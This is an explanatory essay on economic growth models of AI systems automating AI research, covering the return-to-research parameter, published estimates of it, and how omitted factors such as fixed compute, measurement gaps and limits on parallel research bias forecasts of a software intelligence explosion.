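# Factors missing from growth models of AI-driven AI research, and how they bias forecasts

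## How growth models describe AI speeding up AI research

Growth models of AI research are small systems of equations, borrowed from the economics of innovation, that relate the work people and machines put into improving AI to the resulting improvement. Economists and forecasters use them to study a feedback loop. AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and this work produces better systems, which then do the same work better. If the loop is strong enough, AI progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips. If it is weaker, AI still helps, but progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

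Most of this modelling concerns software: training methods, model architectures, data, and the code around a trained model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips, which AI can also help design, require years of manufacturing and construction. A large, rapid acceleration from software alone is called a software intelligence explosion. Self-sustaining acceleration is the weaker condition that AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour and physical compute (computing hardware) stay fixed. The more popular phrase "recursive self-improvement" has caused much confusion. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observe that some people use it for any feedback,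 and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

### Two opposing forces

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the simplest version of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, a fixed stock of computers is just large enough to run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers.

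Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on how many more papers each one takes than the last. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the times keep shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit within eight months. Between these two cases, the time per doubling stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled.

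Nobody believes the toy model's prediction that progress will become infinite in eight months, but the model is useful because it isolates two forces found in every later model. The research workforce grows, and ideas get harder to find.

### The law of motion

The standard equation for the same story comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take as their starting point for AI:

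dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

Here A is software quality, or how much AI performance a fixed amount of compute yields. Researchers usually measure it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's results with a third of the compute, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising.

R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and the compute both use to run experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because the extra researchers repeat one another's work.

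The exponent β (beta) captures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) R^λ

When research effort is constant, each doubling of A divides this growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves half as fast in percentage terms, so steady growth requires ever more research effort.

When A grows at a steady rate, A^(−β) R^λ must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of R. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R is therefore λ/β. This ratio is called the return to research, r, and it is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy example, paper requirements that triple each time correspond to an r of about 0.63, and requirements that grow by half each time correspond to an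 r of about 1.7. Because r is a ratio of two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from historical data, before AI has automated anything.

### The condition under full automation

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so that R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

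and so a growth rate of

(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r exceeds 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

The model depends most on the step R = kA, which Chan and colleagues defend in two cases. If A measures inference efficiency (how little compute a trained model needs to run), the step is sound, because halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run twice as many. If A measures training efficiency, better software makes AI systems more capable rather than more numerous, and the step holds only if the "effective number" of researchers rises linearly with capability. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable. This second case is the one that matters in practice, since the existing estimates of r for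 AI come from training efficiency. A very able researcher may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the linear assumption understates the feedback, but nobody has good data on how many less capable researchers would equal a more capable one.

### What the history says about r

The estimates most often cited come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a piece for the research group Epoch AI. They counted published papers in three subfields as a stand-in for research effort, and set the counts against existing estimates of how fast software in each subfield had improved. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% credible intervals, the ranges that hold r with 90% probability given the data and the model, are wide:

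| Subfield | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1, and only barely. The ranges also depend on some generous assumptions. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, rather than yearly data, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

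The second method for language models replaces paper counts with OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If compute is weighted at two-thirds of research effort, the logarithmic growth rates are about 1.15 a year for inputs and 1.1 for efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. The estimate for language models is therefore well above the threshold with paper counts and just under it with OpenAI's inputs. Both are reasonable measures of effort, so giving both results seems to represent what is known more fairly than any single interval.

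### The 17-month extrapolation

Chan and colleagues use the paper-count estimates to ask how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging the central values across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone currently doubles training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings and summing the series gives

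4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues work this out in a supplement to their paper, and in the main text they make the result conditional on r staying at these levels and no other bottleneck emerging.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is doubtful because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by 2.6, as if each new colleague made all the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data cannot determine λ and β separately, and hope that the estimate of their ratio is still sound. Whether progress accelerates depends only on that ratio, r, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between the exponents. Lower values of λ can fit the estimated r equally well and give longer times. With r still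 at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, the same calculation gives about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

The starting point matters as much. The calculation begins at today's pace, although full automation would presumably bring a jump. Elsewhere in the supplement, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. At some 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, that equals the output of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. With λ at 1.40, even a thousandfold rise in R would make discovery about 16,000 times faster overnight under the law of motion. Starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months avoids this absurd result by leaving out the jump. Forethought takes a middle course, guessing that the doubling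 time would fall to "a month or two" once AI can do all the research. If the first doubling took one month, a further tenfold acceleration from that faster pace would take less than four months.

The equation also has no upper limit on software quality, so the series that reaches a tenfold pace at 17 months reaches infinite quality before month 19. The figure is best read as what the feedback would do on its own.

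### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition from full automation to any mixture of human and AI research. They draw the model as a diagram in which each arrow runs from an input to an output and is labelled with an elasticity. They then multiply the elasticities along each path from software quality (A) to the rate of discovery (dA/dt), and add the products. If the total exceeds 1, a one percent rise in software quality raises the rate of discovery by more than one percent, and growth accelerates.

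Jones's original model has a single feedback path, in which existing ideas affect the search for new ones with an elasticity of 1 − β. This elasticity can exceed 1 on its own only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have not found this, and growth in those industries has needed ever more researchers.

AI adds a second path. Better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort produces discoveries. The condition becomes

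(1 − β) + λ × (response of R to A) > 1

where the response of R to A is itself a product: the elasticity of capabilities to software quality, times the elasticity of research effort to capabilities. Take the averaged exponents from the extrapolation. Under full automation R rises one for one with A, the paths contribute −0.01 and 1.40, and the total is 1.39. If AI does only part of the research, so that a one percent rise in software quality adds just half a percent to research effort, the second path shrinks to 0.70 and the total falls to 0.69. The same exponents now describe progress that slows down.

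Rearranging the condition gives a more convenient form:

r × (response of R to A) > 1

The left-hand side is the feedback strength. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a rough calibration that it is currently below 1. Most of the disputed factors affect the second term. If research also needs human judgement or experimental compute, and these do not grow with A, better software adds less and less to research effort.

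Other feedback loops run through money. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys compute and data, which raise capabilities again. When several stocks accumulate at once, the condition applies to the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities rather than to a simple sum of paths, as shown in the network model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). The strength of each loop is still the product of the strengths of its links.

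Elasticities also change as progress continues. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. A condition that holds today may therefore produce a growth spurt that ends when the easy component can't be improved further.

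### What the main models contain

Tom Davidson wrote the first detailed model of this kind for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and described it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). In the model, AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Epoch AI coded the simulation and published it as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to the review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

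Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extended this approach to the whole economy. In the model, investment buys chips and funds hardware and software research, the resulting compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Adjustment costs slow the build-up of compute and other capital. Forethought instead limited the approach to software progress on a fixed stock of hardware. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) then added an initial jump in research speed and a ceiling on how good software can get.

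| Model | Inside the model | Fixed or absent |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Hardware and software research; investment out of output; adjustment costs; gradual automation of tasks | Data; software gains that vary with the scale of training; productivity growth unrelated to AI |
| Forethought | AI researchers improving software; ideas getting harder to find | Compute stock fixed; limits on experiments and training time discussed outside the equation |
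| Davidson and Houlden | The same loop, with an initial jump and a ceiling | Compute stock fixed |
| Chan and colleagues, supplement | The software loop under full automation | Bottlenecks in compute and data; partial automation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Human labour, three uses of compute, data and revenue, each with its own elasticity | Values for several of the elasticities, for want of company data |

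The broad models leave out detail about how research works, and the narrow ones leave out most of the surrounding economy. Neither omission is a mistake in itself, but two forecasts can differ because they omit different things, even when they use the same values for every parameter they share.

### Whether, how fast and how far

The equations separate the intelligence explosion, which people often argue about as a single proposition, into three questions. A missing factor may affect only one of them.

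Whether progress accelerates depends only on the feedback strength, r, and is of little use for predicting how fast progress will be. In a case Forethought works through, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r at 1.05, λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress accelerates, but it takes about ten years to reach ten times its initial pace. Showing that a neglected factor lowers r from 1.05 to 0.95 would therefore change the forecast from acceleration to deceleration, but would hardly change the progress expected over the next decade.

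The speed of progress depends on the starting pace and on λ − β, as the extrapolation showed. It also depends on steps that take a fixed amount of calendar time, such as a long training run, but no exponent in the law of motion represents these.

How far the acceleration goes depends on how long the feedback strength, r, stays above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, because software on a given stock of chips has physical and computational limits. They also accept that nobody knows where those limits lie. Their tenfold acceleration requires software quality to rise about 370-fold on fixed hardware. If software quality could rise only 100-fold, and the exponents stayed the same until then, the pace would peak at about six times today's.

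## How a missing factor distorts the estimate

Feedback strength is the product of the return to research, r, and how much research effort rises when software quality rises. Forecasters estimate r from historical data and assume or model the second number. A factor missing from the model can distort either number, and the direction of the error depends on how the factor behaved in the past and how it will behave over the forecast period.

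| What the model leaves out | Error in the feedback strength |
|---|---|
| An input that grew in the past but will not grow in the forecast, such as experimental compute | Too high |
| A path by which better software returns to research, such as cheaper experiments | Too low |
| The fall of an elasticity as progress continues | Right today, too high later |
| Gains that the measure of progress misses, such as better training after the main run, or the use of tools | Too low, because r is too low |

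### An input that stops growing

Suppose research effort combines labour, L, whether human or artificial, with experimental compute, E:

R = L^s E^(1−s)

The exponent s is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. If s is 0.5, doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by 41%.

Write g_A, g_L and g_E for the growth rates of software quality, labour and experimental compute. Research effort then grows at s g_L + (1−s) g_E, and when software quality grows steadily, g_A is r times that rate. Someone who has no data on compute, and simply divides growth in software quality by growth in labour, gets

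measured r = g_A / g_L = r [s + (1−s) g_E/g_L]

The second term in the bracket is compute's contribution, which the calculation counts as labour's. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so better software increases only labour. A one percent improvement in software raises L by one percent but R by only s percent, so the feedback strength is r·s.

In an illustrative case, s is 0.5, labour and compute grew at the same rate, and the measured r is 1.4. The bracket equals 1, so the measured r is correct. But the feedback strength is 0.7, which changes the forecast from acceleration to deceleration. If λ is 1, a model that treats labour as the whole of research effort predicts that each doubling of software quality takes 18% less time than the last. A model that includes compute and holds it fixed predicts that each doubling takes 16% more time.

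If compute grew faster than labour, an r measured from labour growth alone is too high. In the OpenAI figures for 2022 to 2025, dividing software progress by staff growth alone gives an r of about 1.29. Counting compute as two-thirds of research effort lowers r to 0.96. If the feedback loop increases only labour, the r that applies is a third of that, or 0.32, which is about a quarter of the estimate from staff growth alone.

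Ho and Whitfill apply the last step of this correction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Multiplying their central estimates by labour's share of one-third lowers them from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. They use paper counts as a proxy for all research effort, including compute. If paper counts track only the number of researchers, and compute grew faster than that number, the reduction should be larger.

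Omitting experimental compute would be harmless if compute had not grown. The bracket in the formula would then equal s, and the measured r would be the r·s that the forecast needs, because the data would already reflect more researchers sharing a fixed stock of computers. An omitted input biases the forecast only if it behaves differently there than it did in the data. That difference is large in software-only models such as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, so any r estimated from years of fast compute growth needs adjusting before it is used in them.

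### A missing return path

Omitting a feedback path has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of all the paths from software quality to new discoveries, so leaving out a helpful path makes the total too low.

In the example above, software affected research only by multiplying labour. But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Forethought argues that algorithmic improvements have historically done this. If a one percent improvement in software allows half a percent more experiments, research effort rises by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 percent. The feedback strength is then 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05, just above the threshold again. If the same improvement allows one percent more experiments, the feedback strength returns to 1.4.

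Ignoring the fixed supply of compute and ignoring the possibility that experiments will need less compute bias a forecast in opposite directions, so the two errors can cancel. A forecaster who corrects only the first could end up further from the truth than one who corrects neither.

Paths that run through revenue allow the stock of chips to grow. Leaving them out biases a forecast of how fast AI will actually improve, but not an answer to the software-only question, which holds chips fixed by definition. Forethought acknowledges that hardware will probably keep growing after AI can do all the research, and that this makes an intelligence explosion more likely than its software-only analysis implies.

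### An elasticity that falls

The exponent s was constant in the example, which means that doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by the same percentage however many of them already share each chip. Suppose instead that research effort is

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

with L and E both starting at 1. This describes inputs that replace each other less easily (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5). Labour's elasticity starts at 0.5, as before. With compute fixed, it falls to a third once labour has doubled and to one-eleventh once labour has grown tenfold. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double research effort.

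If r is 3, the feedback strength starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when labour has doubled, and falls to 0.27 when labour has grown tenfold. A model with a constant elasticity would keep it at 1.5. Historical data might not reveal this difference, because if labour and compute grew in step, labour's elasticity stayed at 0.5 and the two equations fit the past equally well. How easily labour can replace compute is an open question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two specifications.

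Elasticities can also rise, at least for a time, as AI takes over more kinds of research task. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been increasing. If so, holding it at 9% would make forecasts for the next few years too low, even if compute later becomes the limit.

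### Gains that the measure misses

Researchers can't observe software quality directly, so they have to infer it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for estimating returns to research, describes two ways to do this. Researchers can track the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a given benchmark, or they can fit a statistical model of performance to many systems and extract a single average rate of improvement. Neither method is fully satisfactory, because software gains differ from problem to problem and may be larger for big applications than for small ones.

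Most estimates for language models cover the main training run and leave out later gains from fine-tuning, prompting, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages). Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this type often improved performance in particular domains as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Some advances are hard to express as efficiency gains. For example, ChatGPT came from modifying GPT-3.5 so that it could hold a useful conversation, and there is no agreed method for converting that change into a multiple of compute.

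If the missing gains grow at a rate g_P, measured r is too low by g_P divided by the growth rate of research effort. Only continuing growth changes the trend, so a single past jump matters less than it may seem. But the possible error is large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1. Forethought reports that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months, not counting these later enhancements. The cost of running a model of given performance halved about every 3.6 months, though that figure also includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought uses an estimate of six months. With OpenAI's input growth of about 1.15 a year, the eight-month figure gives an r of 0.9, the six-month figure 1.2, and the 3.6-month figure 2.0. The figures cover different periods, so these values are only a rough guide to how sensitive r is.

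Other measurement problems push r down or have no obvious direction. Ho and Whitfill think that if the output that matters is intelligence rather than efficiency, it has plausibly grown more slowly, which would lower r. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a statistical objection to the best-known estimate for language models. Developers may decide how much compute to use partly based on the quality of their algorithms, which outsiders can't fully observe. This makes it hard to separate the contribution of the algorithms from that of the compute.

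### Estimating r from history

The simplest method, and the one used so far, is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. This is exact when both grow at steady exponential rates, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Computer chess, which has unusually good data, provides an example.

Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The number of tests grew by 23% a year and the engine's efficiency by 55%, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted the full law of motion to 255 observations, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps, r came out at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division was nearly three times too high, and on the wrong side of the threshold. It works poorly when λ is small, and for Stockfish λ was only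 about 0.39. (The input here is also closer to experimental compute than to labour, since it counts tests and not programmers.)

No comparable series exists for most of AI. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for 2012 to 2022. Before using any data, they chose a deliberately vague prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The single observation narrowed that range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. This narrowing depends on both the law of motion and the input measure being right, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the wrong researchers were counted.

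More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues had annual figures on US productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014. The two series rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 years of data provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The ratio of the two parameters, r, is easier to estimate, but only if one assumes that research drives productivity. From the data alone, the researchers could not reject, at the usual significance levels, the hypothesis that measured research input had no effect.

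Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, doubt that such models and measures can establish that ideas are getting harder to find. They accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity in agriculture and most other sectors, but dispute that this shows researchers becoming less productive. If they are right, estimates of r for software, which use the same framework with less data, deserve even less confidence than their intervals suggest. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defends software as arguably the closest available proxy for AI research, which is a reason to study it but doesn't improve the input data.

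### Counting researchers

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers that OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, lists under both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Both counts are weak proxies for labour. An author count gives a student who contributes to one paper the same weight as someone who works on computer vision full time, and it misses company staff who don't publish. Neither count directly measures the work of training models, which makes up much of AI research.

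Counting the research in one field can also miss contributions from other fields. Language models rely on residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network unchanged. Ho and Whitfill point out that this technique owes a great deal to work in computer vision. A count of language papers omits the people who developed it.

The estimate of r depends on how fast the count of researchers grows, so missing half of them doesn't bias it if that half grows at the same rate as the rest. But a narrow count usually grows faster than a wide one, because a new specialism starts from a low base. Suppose software quality doubles every year. If the number of specialists also doubles every year, r is 1. If the number of researchers in the wider field doubles only every two years, r is 2. So the estimate is too low if the count is too narrow, and too high if it is too wide.

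The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI estimate of 0.96, which leaves out academic research. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also note that ideas from outside the large companies may be less useful if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models, so the size of the increase is unclear.

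There may be no correct boundary for which research to count. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose 2020 study is the standard source on ideas getting harder to find, wanted to include the falling price of light. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and the team could not construct a research series that covered everything relevant.

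Measuring effort by money avoids the boundary problem within a company but makes the estimate depend on prices. When a field expands quickly, wages rise, so doubling spending on researchers buys less than twice as much research, and the estimate of r is too low. Using compute spending makes the estimate too high, because chips become cheaper per operation and the quantity of compute grows faster than spending. Fast progress may also attract effort as well as result from it, because researchers and funders move into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues say that this could bias their chess result in either direction, and they found no good way to correct for it.

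Better data would have to come from the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI developers to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Those shares would help determine s, which decided the conclusion in the worked example.

### Counting a friction twice

An estimate of r may already include much of the friction that a growth model seems to neglect, because it comes from the work of real researchers, who duplicated one another's experiments, waited for training runs and sat in meetings. A forecaster who reduces r to allow for that friction may therefore count much of it twice.

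Suppose duplication means that each 1% increase in the number of researchers adds only 0.8% to useful effort. If r would have been 1.5 without duplication, the estimate from historical data will be 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A forecaster who multiplies this by 0.8 again gets 0.96, and wrongly concludes that progress would slow down.

The correction should cover only what changes. If AI researchers, perhaps because they are copies of one another, duplicated so much work that one percent more of them added just 0.6%, the right value of r would be 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a quarter below the measured 1.2. Reducing 1.2 by the full 40% would count the old duplication twice, since the measured value already includes it. A friction that has always wasted the same fraction of everyone's time needs no correction to r. It slows progress, but a constant fraction drops out of growth rates, so it doesn't affect whether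 progress accelerates.

Multiplying r by labour's share to account for fixed compute is not double counting, because the historical data come from years when compute was growing fast and so reflect little of the shortage that a fixed stock of chips would cause. The data do already reflect some waiting for training runs, since researchers have always had to wait. If AI speeds up everything else, waiting will take up a larger share of the process, and the correction should include only that increase.

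### A dispute about Davidson's model

These distinctions help sort the objections in a critical review of Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model. The reviewer argued that the model neglected the limited supply of good training data, the weakness of current systems at abstraction and causal reasoning, and practical delays. The reviewer also thought the model's assumptions about economic growth were too aggressive and its penalty for doing research in parallel was too mild.

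Davidson agreed with the direction of the point about data, but thought that AI-generated text might eventually be better than random internet text. He suggested that abstraction might improve with scale, because understanding causes helps a model predict unseen text. He conceded that full automation might need new algorithms, for instance for memory, which could delay it significantly. The reviewer was not persuaded about data or abstraction, because synthetic data would have to be faithful both to individual facts and to their overall distribution, and the fact that causal understanding is useful doesn't mean that current models have it.

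Davidson called his own growth assumptions unrealistic but doubted that they affected the result much. He thought the size of the economy matters less than the fraction of it invested in AI, and that delays would make a large difference mainly if investors waited to see results before committing more money. Neither the growth assumptions nor the delays affect r, but both could change the dates in a forecast.

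The disagreement about parallel research is closer to one about double counting. Davidson accepted that his penalty might be too small, but gave two reasons why historical data could exaggerate it. Salaries rise when a field expands, so extra spending appears to produce less research than it should. The average quality of researchers also falls as a field recruits more widely, whereas additional copies of an AI system are as good as the first. A forecast that applied the historical penalty unchanged would therefore include two frictions that AI labour may not face, and would underestimate the feedback.

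Another commenter questioned whether the penalty for parallel work should apply to every kind of help from AI. If AI takes over the coding and the same researchers work twice as fast, nobody has added any parallel work. Davidson had made the related point in his reply that the more severe the penalty, the more a company gains by running fewer AI researchers at higher speed.

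## Research steps that must follow one another

The penalty for parallel work in Davidson's model covers two problems. Researchers who work at the same time repeat one another's work, and some research can't begin until other research has finished. Most growth models account for duplication but not for the order in which research must be done.

A thousand researchers working for a day supply as many researcher-days as one researcher working for a thousand days. But the lone researcher can use the result of each experiment to design the next. If each cycle takes a week, the lone researcher can complete more than 140. The thousand researchers must choose all their experiments at once, before seeing any results, and many will choose the same ones. Repeated work is also worth much less in research than in production. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological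 singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as much of everything, whereas a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing to the first.

### Unlimited researchers, unlimited speed

In the law of motion, the rate of discovery is proportional to R^λ. If λ is 0.5, a thousand researchers make as much progress in a day as one researcher makes in about 32 days. Adding researchers therefore brings steeply diminishing returns, but the formula sets no upper limit on the rate of discovery.

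Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. They have to identify possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of engineers using today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Under a constant λ of 0.5, however, 2.8 billion times as much research effort would produce a year's progress in ten minutes. The same assumption implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress.

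This flaw does little harm when research effort doubles every few years, but it matters more in a forecast where the workforce grows a thousandfold almost overnight. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion could produce. They add that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast, so the models must fail at some level of research effort. Nobody knows whether that level is a hundred or a million times today's.

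### How λ can appear to exceed 1

The published estimates for AI seem to have the opposite problem. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, states the usual restriction that λ is at most 1, but Chan and colleagues took an average of 1.40 from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. At that value, a thousand researchers would do in one day what takes one researcher 43 years.

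The data determine only the ratio of λ to β, which explains most of this conflict. A λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5 gives almost the same r as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, so the higher λ is not evidence that researchers have stopped duplicating work.

Omitting an input can also inflate estimates of λ. In the OpenAI figures for 2022 to 2025, staff grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.83 a year, and total research effort, including compute, grew at about 1.15. If the true λ were 1, someone who counted only staff would estimate it as 1.38. The published average is close to this, possibly because of the same omission, but the match may be a coincidence because the published estimates measured research effort from publication records in other periods.

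Real increasing returns are also possible. Ord considers a case where researchers each learn a little from all the others, so each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number, L. The elasticity is then 1 + 1/ln(L). This is about 1.14 for a thousand researchers and reaches 1.4 only in a field of about twelve, so even this optimistic case can't justify 1.40 for a large workforce.

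Another reason not to apply a historical λ to a sudden increase is that people got better at dividing problems and combining results as research fields grew. Trammell thinks these methods usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the methods did. If so, a λ estimated from those years partly reflects better organisation, which wouldn't arrive automatically with a million extra AI systems. The choice of λ greatly affects the initial jump. A thousandfold rise in research effort makes discovery 16,000 times faster at a λ of 1.40, but only about 15 times faster at Stockfish's 0.39.

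### A limit that technology can raise

Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes an alternative in his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* and the accompanying article. He adds an input called parallelization technology, which is anything that lets people or machines divide research, work on the parts at the same time, coordinate, and combine the results. In the robot factory, this might be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. Trammell's example from AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more compute productively.

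Effective research effort now depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them together. A simple way to write this is

effective research effort = min(R, P)

where P is the amount of research effort that today's methods can absorb. Beyond that point, another researcher adds nothing. P is finite at any moment but can rise, and raising it is itself a research problem.

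Two bottlenecks keep P finite in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, since many computations can't start until earlier ones have finished. More chips allow more experiments to run side by side, but each experiment gets shorter only if the technology improves, for instance through faster chips. A company couldn't avoid the problem by trying everything at once, because a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and fit their work together.

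Whether automated research leads to an explosion now depends on how fast P improves. If P keeps up with research inputs, the standard result holds. Trammell finds that if P falls behind research inputs but still outpaces the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If P improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't keep raising it indefinitely.

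The law of motion gives a rough version of this condition. Let a 1% rise in software quality raise P by φ (phi) percent, and let P already be the scarcer input. Effective research effort then grows as A^φ instead of A, and the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

r × φ > 1

With r at 1.39, φ has to exceed 0.72, and a φ of 0.8 is only slightly above that. If φ is 0.8 and λ is 1, each doubling of software quality takes about 5% less time than the last, compared with 18% less when nothing limits parallel work. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a tenfold acceleration then takes about six years instead of 23 months.

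The limit may not bind at first. New AI researchers can start with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same working context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with machines could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. If P starts at ten times the research effort in use, the limit binds after a 100-fold rise in software quality when φ is 0.5, but only after a 100,000-fold rise when φ is 0.8. Software may well have reached other limits by then. So a forecaster needs to know both φ and the size of the initial jump.

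### No measurement yet

Trammell does not calibrate the new parameter. He describes its value as an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied, so the values of φ above are illustrative.

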